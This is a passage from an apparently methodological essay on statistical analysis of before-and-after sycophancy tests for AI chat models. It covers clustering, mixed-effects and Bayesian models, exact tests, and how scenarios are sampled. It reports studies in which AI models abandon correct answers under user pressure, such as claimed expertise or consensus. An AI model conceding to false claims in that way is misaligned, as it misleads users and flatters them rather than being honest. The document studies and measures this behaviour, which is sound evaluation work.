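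If a model has to be simplified, the slope for the intervention should be the last term removed. Barr and colleagues found that removing the correlation between intercepts and slopes, or even the intercepts, kept the false-positive rate at about 6%. If no model with that slope can be fitted, a t-test on scenario averages is safer than a mixed-effects model without the slope.

### Six models on the same questions

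Mandujano Reyes shows how much the choice of random effects matters in a real evaluation. The study compares six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers 14 subjects.

The first version of the analysis had a random intercept for each subject but not for each question. The standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about the same as if the models had answered different questions. Adding a random intercept for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 points from a paired test of the best and worst models.

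The estimated variances explain the drop. Subjects account for about 5% of the total variance in scores, questions for 29% and the remainder for 65%. Without a random intercept for questions, their 29% counts as noise in the comparison, which made the standard error too large here. Leaving out a random slope makes the standard error too small, because the slope accounts for real uncertainty in the comparison.

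The study also shows an advantage of analysing several versions together. In a simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs without adjusting for multiple comparisons produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, while a single overall test did so 5% of the time. Among the six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before adjustment, and three did afterwards. A developer who tries several new prompts at once faces the same risk of false differences.

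One disadvantage is that the mixed-effects model applies the same standard error to every pair. In separate paired tests, the standard errors ranged from 0.0113 to 0.0140. The smallest was for Yi-6B and its chat version, which probably tend to fail on the same questions. The shared figure of 0.0130 is about 15% too large for that pair. Two versions of one chat model would resemble each other in the same way, so the shared figure could be too large for them too.

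Mandujano Reyes recommends random intercepts for both the cluster and the question within it, and names multi-turn conversations as one use. In a before-and-after test, this would mean an intercept for each scenario and another for each turn position within it. Both would cancel in the comparison. The remaining noise in the model would be independent across turn pairs, so the standard error would be the same as if the developer had counted every turn pair separately, which is 3.2 points in the earlier 200-pair example. The model therefore also needs a random slope for the version. The MMLU-Pro analysis did not have this problem at the question level, because each model answered each question only once.

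A mixed-effects model can also estimate no clustering when some exists. In an early version of a separate simulation, Mandujano Reyes generated weakly clustered pass/fail scores and fitted a model with random intercepts. The model could estimate both clustering variances as zero, which gave the same results as ignoring clustering. Mandujano Reyes switched to calculating Miller's standard error directly. An analyst who gets a variance of zero should also calculate that standard error before concluding that the turns are independent.

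### A sycophancy study with random intercepts

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) uses a logistic mixed-effects model to study sycophancy in five AI models that reason about images. A user asserts a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as stating it flatly, claiming to be an expert or saying that everyone else agrees. The user does this either in the first message or after the model has answered correctly.

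The fixed effects are the AI model, the dataset, the type of pressure and the setting (single-turn or multi-turn), plus interactions between the setting and each of the other three. The variable "turn" in the formula records the setting, not the position of a reply in the conversation. The only random effect is an intercept for each item, where an item is one question about one image. There are 13,548 observations of 388 items, or about 35 per item.

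The items differ widely in their intercepts, whose variance of 2.745 on the log-odds scale is 45% of the variance that the fixed effects leave unexplained. Islam and colleagues rightly say this justifies a mixed-effects model over an ordinary logistic regression. But the intercept variance doesn't show whether items also differ in their response to pressure. The model assumes that a claim of expertise, for example, shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every item. By Barr and colleagues' rule, the model should have random slopes, and without them some of its standard errors are probably too small.

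This matters most for the closer comparisons. In the single-turn setting, the odds of sycophantic reasoning were 1.47 times as high when the user claimed expertise as when the user cited other people's agreement (interval 1.09 to 1.97). If the standard error were a third larger, the interval would include 1, the value for no difference. Other findings have more room for error. On questions about medical images, multi-turn pressure more than doubled the odds of sycophancy, and the standard error would have to be almost five times as large to put that in doubt. The confidence intervals for the failure rates are also safer, because Islam and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole items.

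A follow-up analysis supports the argument that variation is a finding. Islam and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each type of pressure and compared the sources of variation on the log-odds scale:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Items | 2.26 |
| AI models | 1.43 |
| Types of pressure | 0.94 |
| Paraphrases of the same type | 0.45 |

The question itself mattered far more than how the user applied pressure, and the exact wording mattered least. A developer could conclude that new questions would add more to a test than new paraphrases.

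### Effects in one scenario and on average

Logistic models raise a further problem because the effect of a change on the odds in a given scenario (the conditional odds ratio) differs from its effect on the overall odds (the marginal odds ratio).

Suppose a new prompt lowers the failure rate from 90% to 50% in half of the scenarios and from 50% to 10% in the other half. The odds of failure fall by a factor of 9 in every scenario, from 9 to 1 in the first group and from 1 to 1/9 in the second. Overall, the failure rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the odds fall by a factor of only 5.4, because averaging probabilities and then converting them to odds gives a different answer from converting first. The fall in percentage points is 40 both within each group and overall.

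The same gap appears in the earlier table of 200 scenarios, where the new version fixed 30 and broke 12. If p is the old version's failure probability in a scenario and q is the new version's, and the two verdicts are otherwise independent, then

probability of fixed / probability of newly broken = p(1 − q) / [(1 − p)q].

The conditional odds ratio is a scenario's odds of failure under the old version divided by its odds of failure under the new one. If that ratio is the same in every scenario, we can estimate it by dividing the number of fixed scenarios by the number of newly broken ones, however much the scenarios differ in difficulty. Here the estimate is 30/12 = 2.5. The overall failure counts, 80 out of 200 under the old version and 62 out of 200 under the new one, give a marginal odds ratio of (80/120) / (62/138) = 1.48.

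Either figure can be correct, but readers may easily confuse them. Someone who applied the ratio of 2.5 to the old failure rate of 40% would expect a new rate of 21%, but the actual rate was 31%.

Islam and colleagues warn that their odds ratios are conditional and larger than the marginal ones. In their single-turn setting, the conditional odds of sycophantic reasoning were 14.6 times as high when the user flatly stated the wrong answer as when the user expressed complete conviction. The overall rates were 57% and 25%, which give a marginal odds ratio of about 4. According to a standard approximation, averaging over items alone would reduce 14.6 to about 7. Averaging over AI models and datasets, which also differ widely, accounts for the rest of the difference.

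A developer usually wants to know how many failures the change prevents on average. Generalised estimating equations can estimate this directly. With a mixed-effects model, the analyst has to calculate the predicted failure rate under each version, average it over the distribution of scenarios, and subtract one average from the other. Reporting that difference in percentage points, alongside the variation between scenarios, avoids most confusion.

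### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian mixed-effects model, often called a hierarchical model, starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible different values are before the analyst sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution for every unknown quantity. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst can also use the posterior to state the probability that the failure rate fell, which a p-value does not give.

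*LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of a tutoring version of Google's Gemini, used mixed-effects models because the same people role-played as learners with each system several times. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's tool for running evaluations.

Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimated its accuracy as 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall accuracy at about 66%, midway between the two areas, because it gave them equal weight. An analyst could also weight them equally without Bayesian methods.

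The prior can keep variance estimates from collapsing to zero by favouring small positive values over zero itself, but if it favours small values too strongly, it can make the estimated variation too low. In the Claude example, the prior for variation between areas strongly favours values below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, but there were thousands of questions, enough data to override it. A developer who copied that prior for the random slope in a test with 40 scenarios would be assuming that nearly all scenarios respond alike, and the interval for the average effect could be too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is open to criticism, but answer that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them. They recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it makes sense.

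Fitting the model also takes more care than running a t-test. The software draws thousands of samples from the posterior, usually in four separate chains, and the analyst has to check that the chains agree. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a library that mostly avoids Bayesian methods, but also describes one of the library's recommended intervals as evidence in their favour.

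Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing two models does not suit a paired test. Under this rule, two models differ if their credible intervals do not overlap, and perform equally well if one interval lies entirely inside the other. In the 200-scenario example, the ordinary 95% intervals overlap, running from about 33% to 47% for the old version and from 25% to 37% for the new one, yet the paired difference is clearly above zero. The rule for equal performance is even riskier, because a very small test produces wide intervals, and one can easily contain the other. The analyst should instead calculate the difference in failure rates for each posterior sample and report the interval for that difference. To claim that a change made no practical difference, the developer should decide in advance what range of differences would be negligible and check that the whole interval falls within it.

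## Whether the methods hold with few scenarios

Hand-written sycophancy tests often have only a few dozen scenarios. Longer conversations do not make up for this, because cluster-robust standard errors, generalised estimating equations and the cluster bootstrap all estimate uncertainty from the differences between scenarios. A test with 10 scenarios of 25 turns has 250 turn pairs, but only 10 results from which to estimate how much scenarios vary.

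### Why the standard errors are too small

The true standard error depends on how far scenarios tend to fall from the true average improvement. Since nobody knows the true average, the formula uses the observed one, which is closer to the data because it is calculated from the same scenarios. This makes the clustered variance too small on average, by 10% with 10 scenarios of equal length. Many programs correct for this by multiplying the variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of scenarios.

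The estimate is also noisy. If a few scenarios happen to give similar results, the standard error will be too small and a chance difference can look significant. A t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier. The following table shows what happens if an analyst instead keeps 1.96 and uses Miller's clustered formula, which has no K/(K − 1) factor. It assumes that scenario averages are normally distributed and that the change has no average effect.

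| Scenarios | Correct multiplier for a 95% interval | False-positive rate without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 15% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 7% |
| 40 | 2.02 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.97 | 5% |

These errors are modest compared with the effect of counting turns separately, but they get worse when scenarios differ in length. Suppose one scenario has 12 turn pairs, four others have four each, and every turn pair in a scenario shows the same change. The long scenario supplies 43% of the turn pairs and pulls the average towards its own value, which makes its deviation look small. The formula then gives only 58% of the true variance on average, and the K/(K − 1) factor raises this to 73%.

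MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, reject the common rule that 50 clusters are enough. They say the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones. In one simulation they cite, where a single cluster held half of the observations, the false-positive rate rose as the number of other clusters grew, and approached 50% with 201 clusters in total. Very small clusters do little harm but also add little information, so MacKinnon and colleagues would treat a sample of 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones as if it had only 25 clusters.

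They also warn about studies in which only a few clusters receive the treatment. If only one does, the standard error can be too small by a factor of five or more. A before-and-after test avoids this problem for the overall comparison, because every scenario runs on both versions. But the problem returns if, for example, the developer asks whether a new prompt works better on medical questions and only two of the 40 scenarios are medical.

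### Corrections from econometrics

Better standard errors enlarge each scenario's deviation according to how strongly that scenario pulls the average towards itself. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, develop one such "bias-reduced" estimator, CR2. The analyst specifies a simple working model of the correlation within clusters. If that model is true, the corrected variance estimate is exactly right on average. If it is false, some bias remains, but usually much less than without the correction, and the choice of model matters less as the number of clusters grows.

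A jackknife estimator, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV3, leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. It tends to give larger standard errors than CR2.

When all scenarios have the same number of turns, both methods give the same standard error for the average difference as a paired t-test on scenario averages, but they differ when lengths are unequal. In the earlier five-scenario example, where scenario A had 12 turns and improved at all of them, the failure rate per turn fell by 46 points. The standard error was 27 points with Miller's formula, 30 with the K/(K − 1) factor, 34 with CR2 and 39 with the jackknife.

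Pustejovsky and Tipton also use the Satterthwaite approximation to reduce the degrees of freedom when clusters are unequal. In this example, it gives 3 degrees of freedom instead of 4, which raises the multiplier to 3.18. The 95% interval is then 46 points plus or minus 108, which rules out almost nothing, whereas the uncorrected interval of 46 plus or minus 53 looks far more informative.

Pustejovsky and Tipton report that their small-sample test kept the false-positive rate very close to the intended level in simulations. It can test several coefficients at once, which would suit a developer comparing several prompts. MacKinnon and colleagues add that the test rarely gives too many false positives but often gives too few, which reduces its power.

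The wild cluster bootstrap takes a different approach. The economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed its most widely used version in 2008. It creates artificial datasets in which the null hypothesis is true and counts how often they produce a result as extreme as the real one:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest set to zero, and save the residuals.
2. For each cluster, multiply all the residuals by +1 or by −1, choosing at random, and add them back to the fitted values.
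3. Calculate the cluster-robust t statistic for the artificial dataset.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial t statistics that are further from zero than the real one.

All residuals in a cluster change sign together, so the artificial data keep the correlation within clusters. They also keep the original cluster sizes. The ordinary cluster bootstrap instead redraws whole clusters, so a very large cluster can appear several times or not at all.

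MacKinnon and colleagues compared these methods using US survey data on teenagers' work and schooling. They added a randomly generated variable to each regression and repeated this 10,000 times per setting. With a valid test, such a variable should be significant 5% of the time. The table gives the range of false-positive rates across three outcomes and two ways of generating the variable.

| Clusters | Usual cluster-robust error with t distribution | Jackknife error with t distribution | Wild cluster bootstrap |
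|---|---|---|---|
| 51 states | 6.5% to 10.0% | 4.8% to 6.6% | 4.6% to 5.8% |
| 9 regions | 7.2% to 9.1% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 4.9% to 6.8% |

The usual method did about as badly when the clusters were the 51 states as when they were the nine regions, because the states differ so much in size and in how much information they provide. By one measure, the 51 states were equivalent to only 13 to 16 equal clusters, and the nine regions to about seven. Both corrections worked well for both states and regions.

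Choosing the wrong clusters raised the false-positive rate much more than having few clusters did. Ignoring clusters gave rates between 22% and 62%. Treating each state in each year as a separate cluster gave 765 clusters, but the rate with the usual method was still between 15% and 32%. This happened because results from the same state were correlated across years. A developer who treated each rerun of a scenario as its own cluster would make the same mistake.

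The methods worked with nine regions but may not work as well with nine sycophancy scenarios. Each region contained tens of thousands of people, whereas a five-turn scenario has only five turn pairs, each scored +1, 0 or −1. Many scenarios may show no change, and the scenario averages can be far from normally distributed.

### The sign-flip test

In a simple before-and-after comparison, setting the effect to zero leaves each scenario's differences as the residuals. The wild cluster bootstrap then flips the sign of all the differences in randomly chosen scenarios. With few scenarios, a computer can try every combination of signs instead of drawing them at random. This gives the sign-flip test, the permutation test that swaps the "old" and "new" labels for a whole scenario at once.

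In the original five-scenario example with equal lengths, the average improvements were 100, 50, 0, 0 and −25 points. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the other three scenarios matter, and their signs can combine in eight ways. Four of the eight give an overall average at least as far from zero as the observed 25 points, so the p-value is 0.5. Even if all three scenarios had improved, the p-value could not have been below 0.25.

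The sign-flip test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, a scenario is as likely to improve by a given amount as to get worse by that amount. This is true if the change has no effect in any scenario, because the two versions are then interchangeable. It may be false if the change helps some scenarios and harms others, and the effects average to zero.

For example, suppose a new prompt fixes one turn out of five in 80% of possible scenarios and breaks four turns in the other 20%. The average effect is zero, but a sample of 10 scenarios has an 11% chance of containing none of the harmed ones, in which case the prompt appears to help everywhere and the p-value is 0.002. Overall, the false-positive rate is about 11%. A paired t-test does no better with 10 scenarios, though its rate falls to about 8% with 40. A significant result from a very small test is therefore better evidence that the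 change had some effect than that it helped on average.

### The floor on exact p-values

If each conversation has one pass/fail verdict, the sign-flip test is the same as the exact McNemar test. With n discordant pairs (scenarios whose verdict changed), the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. If five scenarios changed and all improved, the p-value is 0.0625. With six, it is 0.031. No result with fewer than six discordant pairs can be significant at the 5% level, however many scenarios were tested.

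| Discordant pairs | Smallest possible p-value | Least lopsided split with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 6 to 0 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 9 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.00006 | 12 to 3 |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 15 to 5 |

The mid-p version needs one fewer changed pair, since five changes in the same direction give p = 0.031. The chi-square version gives p = 0.046 for four changes in the same direction, although four fair coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight.

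In the earlier example with 200 scenarios, 21% of pairs were discordant. At that rate, a test with 10 scenarios would have about two discordant pairs and less than a 1% chance of at least six. The developer could predict before running the test that the exact version would almost certainly not be significant.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models reply to one another (*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*). They used exact McNemar tests and excluded comparisons with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered.

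Their comparisons reused the same 10,000 opening posts, so the rule discarded only small differences. Fewer than 20 discordant pairs out of 10,000 means the two rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a test with 40 scenarios, the same rule could discard a difference of 47 points. It would also discard a result in which 12 scenarios improved and none got worse, which has a p-value of 0.0005.

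The exact test controls false positives with any number of discordant pairs, so it is valid without a minimum. Twenty discordant pairs do not guarantee good power either. If three-quarters of all discordant pairs are truly improvements, a test with 20 of them would detect this only about 62% of the time. A developer with a small test should report the counts in both directions and say that the test was too small to settle the question. If the comparison is left out, readers could mistake its absence for evidence of no change.

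### The dispute over normal-approximation intervals

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, even if the individual observations do not. This justifies the usual 95% interval. Miller recommends using the theorem for any evaluation with "a large number of questions" and scores with finite variance, but does not say how many questions are enough.

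Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using these intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. They ran simulations with known true values and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. For each type of evaluation, they drew 100 sets of true values and generated 200 datasets from each set at every sample size.

The first case was one model answering independent questions, with sample sizes from 3 to 100. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also had low coverage in small samples. The Wilson interval, which uses a better approximation for proportions, worked well, as did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible beforehand.

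The normal interval fails most visibly when a model passes or fails every question. Its estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as happened for some models on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. If a new prompt produced no failures in 20 scenarios, the normal interval for the failure rate would run from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals would both extend to about 16%. If 10 scenarios produced no discordant pairs, the normal interval for the difference would contain only zero, wrongly implying certainty that the change had no effect.

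For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues used 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of about five questions each, much like scenarios with five turns. Cluster-robust intervals and the cluster bootstrap both had low coverage with few clusters. Only a Bayesian model with a term for clustering had the right coverage for every number of clusters.

This comparison favoured the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. When Bowyer and colleagues gave the model a wrong prior for average accuracy, coverage stayed close to ideal, but the model still assumed the same form of clustering as the simulated data. They wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, and they did not test the econometric corrections described above. Their results are strong evidence against the uncorrected interval, but do not show that a Bayesian model performs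 better than a t-test on cluster averages or a wild cluster bootstrap.

Bowyer and colleagues also compared two models, first on separate sets of answers and then on the same questions. In the paired simulations, where the two models' results were usually positively correlated, the normal and bootstrap intervals again had low coverage in small samples. The researchers recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing. They consider separate Bayesian estimates for each model a reasonable, simpler substitute, though these generally performed less well.

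In one of their additional checks, the paired normal interval and the paired Bayesian interval had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when the models differed. This suggests that in before-and-after tests, the normal interval is mainly weak at estimating the size of a real improvement, and that switching to the Bayesian interval would do little to reduce false positives. None of the simulations combined pairing with clustering, as a test that scores every turn does.

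Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller on less than their title suggests. Both papers recommend error bars, use pairing when models answer the same questions, and adjust for clusters. The three clustered benchmarks in Miller's paper have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, where the normal approximation should usually work. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands of examples and avoid naming an exact cut-off. The two papers differ on which method to use by default. Bowyer and colleagues argue that their alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples, so analysts need not guess whether a sample is large enough. That seems right for a single failure rate, where the Wilson interval takes one line of code, but it is less clear for clustered pairs, where the analyst has to build a model and defend its priors.

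### Methods for 10, 40 and 200 scenarios

With about 10 scenarios, the safest choices are the exact or mid-p McNemar test for single verdicts and the sign-flip test for shares of failing turns. If the judge scores every turn, the shares are more useful because more scenarios will show some change. If all 10 do, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. A paired t interval gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. A Bayesian interval is also defensible if the developer states the prior and shows how much the result depends on it. Uncorrected cluster-robust errors, generalised estimating equations and bootstrap percentiles are not reliable at this size. A mixed-effects model has too little data to estimate how much the effect varies.

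At 40 scenarios, a paired t-test on scenario averages becomes a reasonable main analysis. Cluster-robust errors with a t distribution give nearly the same answer if conversations have similar lengths. If they do not, CR2 or the jackknife is safer, and Yang and colleagues' advice favours Durkalski's test among the clustered McNemar tests. The sign-flip test is a quick check on the t-test. In the earlier example with 200 turn pairs from 40 scenarios, its p-value is 0.18 and the t-test's is 0.20. A large gap between the two would suggest that a few scenarios dominate the result. A mixed-effects model with a random slope for the change is usable if its standard error is close to that of the t-test.

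Once there are 200 scenarios, the small-sample corrections hardly change the result, and the choice of method can depend on what the developer wants to estimate. Very unequal conversation lengths and rare failures can still cause problems. If only 2% of the 200 scenarios give different verdicts before and after the change, there are only four discordant pairs, and the exact p-value cannot be lower than 0.125.

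## Which scenarios and users the result speaks for

The standard errors in the previous sections describe how much a result would vary if the developer repeated the test with new scenarios. These standard errors make sense if the scenarios represent a wider population of situations. But a developer may only want to know whether the new version does better on these scenarios. Then the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs in what the models, and any simulated user, write.

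The US standards agency NIST separates these two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

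### The case for treating scenarios as a sample

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for decades. Suppose an experiment finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. If the analysis allows for differences between readers but not between words, a few unusually easy nouns could produce a significant result, and another psychologist using different words might find the opposite. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Researchers were drawing conclusions about the language in general from analyses that treated their chosen words as the whole language.

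Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) defend Clark's position on the grounds that the space of possible words and sentences is too large to handle in any other way. If researchers treat participants as a random sample of people, they should treat the words as a sample too. In the simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation among participants or among words, but not both, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives, which for a nominal 5% test is at least 50%.

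The argument also applies to sycophancy tests because users will bring situations the test team did not think of. Miller makes the same assumption about evaluations in general, treating the questions as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population.

Rerunning the same scenarios cannot show how much the result would change with different scenarios. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model repeated its own answers exactly on every rerun, the second would not be reliably better, because a model's score would typically vary by about five questions from one set of 100 to another. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs.

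### The case for treating the test set as the whole target

Wang accepts that accounting for run-to-run variation is enough when the specific questions are what matters, as in a driving test with published questions. A developer may be in this position before a launch if it has promised to fix 40 known failures and needs to know whether the new version fixes them.

A more general objection to the sampling view is that nobody drew the scenarios at random. A few employees or a language model wrote them. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) notes that a fixed set of tasks makes it hard to reason about performance beyond the benchmark. If every scenario takes place in an office, a standard error that treats them as a sample applies to more office scenarios by the same writers, but not to conversations in which teenagers ask about their relationships.

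In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the decision to cluster should depend on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason by itself. For example, if a study of American workers includes people from every state, there are no unseen states, so a standard error that treats the states as a sample from a larger population will be too large.

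The difference can be large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the relationship between college attendance and earnings for 2.6 million people in the 2000 census, using the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico as 52 clusters. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the cluster-robust one was 0.0269. Their own method, which accounts for the data covering every cluster, gave 0.0035.

They also reject the idea that analysts must choose between full clustering and none. If the study includes a share q of all the clusters in the population, the correct variance is

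q × (variance if the study covers every cluster) + (1 − q) × (usual clustered variance).

The analyst cannot estimate q, the share of all clusters that were sampled, from the data, and so has to know how many clusters exist. The argument for treating the scenarios as a fixed set is weak for a sycophancy test, because forty scenarios are a negligible share of the situations in which a user might push a model to agree. This means q is close to zero and the usual clustered variance is about right. Treating the set as fixed is sound for a closed list of failures or a complete list of situations in a company's policy, but it does not support a claim about users in general.

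### What each choice does to the standard error

Let τ² be the variance of the true improvement across scenarios, as before, and let ω² be the variance of a scenario's measured improvement from one pair of runs to the next. With K scenarios and R runs of each version, the variance of the estimated fall is

ω² / (RK) for these scenarios only, and

(τ² + ω²/R) / K for the wider population.

The earlier example had 40 scenarios with five turns each, a 9-point fall and a within-scenario correlation of 0.4. Suppose half of this correlation arises because the change helps some scenarios more than others, and half because a chance event early in a conversation affects later turns. Then τ² is about 0.04 and ω² about 0.065. The last column of the table shows what happens if the change has no average effect in the wider population but an analyst uses the smaller standard error to make a claim about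 that population.

| Runs of each version | Standard error for these 40 scenarios (points) | Standard error for the wider population (points) | False-positive rate for the wider population with the smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 12% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 30% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 | close to 100% |

With one run per version, the 95% interval for these 40 scenarios is a fall of 1 to 17 points. The interval for the wider population still ranges from a 19-point fall to a 1-point rise. The developer could truthfully report that the new version does better on the test set, but that it is unclear whether it does better in general.

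Turns in the same run are still not independent under the fixed-set view, because a chance concession early in the run can affect every later reply. In the example, the correlation between turn differences across reruns of the same scenario is 0.25, which gives a design effect of 2. An analyst who treated the turns as independent would get a standard error of 2.8 points for these 40 scenarios instead of 4.0.

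Abadie and colleagues' framework has no term for variation between runs. It treats the outcomes each person would have with and without college as fixed, whereas a chat model can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Their argument may remove the uncertainty about unseen scenarios, but not the uncertainty about what happens in a run.

Estimating ω² requires at least two runs of each version, because a single run cannot show how much a score varies. The analyst gives each conversation one score, such as its share of failing turns, and calculates the variance of those scores across reruns for each scenario and version. The estimate of ω² is the sum of the old and new versions' variances for each scenario, averaged over scenarios.

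Repeating the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the overall failure rates is valid but very imprecise. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, estimates made this way had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the question-level scores.

With only one run per version, it may matter little whether the result is meant to cover just the tested scenarios or a wider population of them. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually outweighed variation between questions once the comparison was paired. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from rerunning. If it were exactly half, ignoring it would make the total standard error 11% too small. Adding reruns reduces the error from rerunning but not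 the error from the choice of questions, so the distinction matters more as the developer adds them. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, and sycophancy scenarios may differ more in how they respond to a change.

Developers sometimes try to remove run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, but Miller advises against this. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so reruns agree perfectly, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang saw a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most of the variation was between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and between runs at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering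 the temperature for a test also means testing a different model from the one people will use.

### Choosing the level of clustering

So far, each scenario has counted as one independent unit. That is reasonable if somebody wrote each one separately, but many test sets contain groups of related scenarios. A developer may write 20 templates and have a language model produce ten variants of each, changing the names and the job. Several scenarios may also share a persona (the simulated user's personality and background). Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, describe the same dependence among texts from one book, author or genre, and warn that treating related observations as independent can lead to grossly misleading results.

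The earlier example of 200 scenarios, with 30 fixed and 12 newly broken, had a McNemar p-value of about 0.006. Suppose those scenarios came from 20 templates with ten variants each, and the differences for variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.2. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, the standard error would rise from 3.2 to 5.3 points, and the p-value would be about 0.10. Clustering by conversation or by scenario would not account for this correlation, because it is between different scenarios.

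One common response is to cluster as broadly as possible. The economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller described a consensus "to use bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", up to the point where there are too few. Abadie and colleagues object in the 2017 draft of their paper. They simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 groups, where a treatment had a positive effect in half of the groups and an equally large negative effect in the rest. They drew 1% of the people at random and randomly treated about half of them. In one such sample, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was right because every group was in the sample and individuals received the treatment independently.

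Their argument implies that the cluster should be the largest unit the developer would replace in a fresh test. If a new test would use new templates, the template is the cluster. If it would cover the same eight topics with new scenarios, and those eight are all the topics the developer cares about, clustering by topic is unnecessary. If the eight topics represent the hundreds that users raise, the topic is the cluster, and the developer has only eight clusters.

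The same rule applies to conversations from real users. If the developer draws conversations at random from all traffic and wants the average over conversations, there is no need to cluster by user, even when two conversations come from the same person. If the developer recruits 50 volunteers who each supply 20 conversations, the user is the cluster. Schessl's cluster bootstrap treated its 202 conversations as separate units, but they came from only four people, so they provide little evidence about how results would vary across users.

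A scenario can also share its persona with some scenarios and its topic with others, so that neither grouping is nested in the other. Two-way clustering allows for correlation within both groupings. A mixed-effects model can do the same if it includes random slopes for the change by persona and by topic, but it needs enough personas and enough topics to estimate how much the change varies across each.

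MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, propose using the data to help choose the clustering level. Their test compares a null hypothesis of fine clustering with coarser clustering, and the analyst can repeat it at successively coarser levels. The bootstrap version did well in their simulations. Abadie and colleagues would reply that the test shows whether the level of clustering affects the standard error, not whether the developer sampled templates or topics. The test seems most useful for choosing between levels that both fit how the scenarios came about. With only a few templates, a non-significant result would be weak grounds for ignoring clustering by template.

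### Scenarios chosen because the old version failed

Developers often build a test from past failures, as Anthropic did with its stored conversations. This concentrates effort on the cases that matter most, but it makes an unchanged model look better on the second attempt.

Suppose each scenario has its own probability p that the old version fails, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example. The developer runs every scenario once and keeps the failures. The chance that a random scenario fails once is the average of p, which is 1/2. The chance that it fails on two separate runs is the average of p², which is 1/3. Among scenarios that failed once, the share that fail again is therefore

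(1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

The failure rate drops from 100% to 67% without any change to the model. This is regression to the mean: some of the selected scenarios failed by chance and pass when run again. With 100 selected scenarios, the developer would see about 33 fixed and none newly broken, which gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.00000001. Correcting for clustering would not help, because it adjusts the standard error and the error here is in the estimate.

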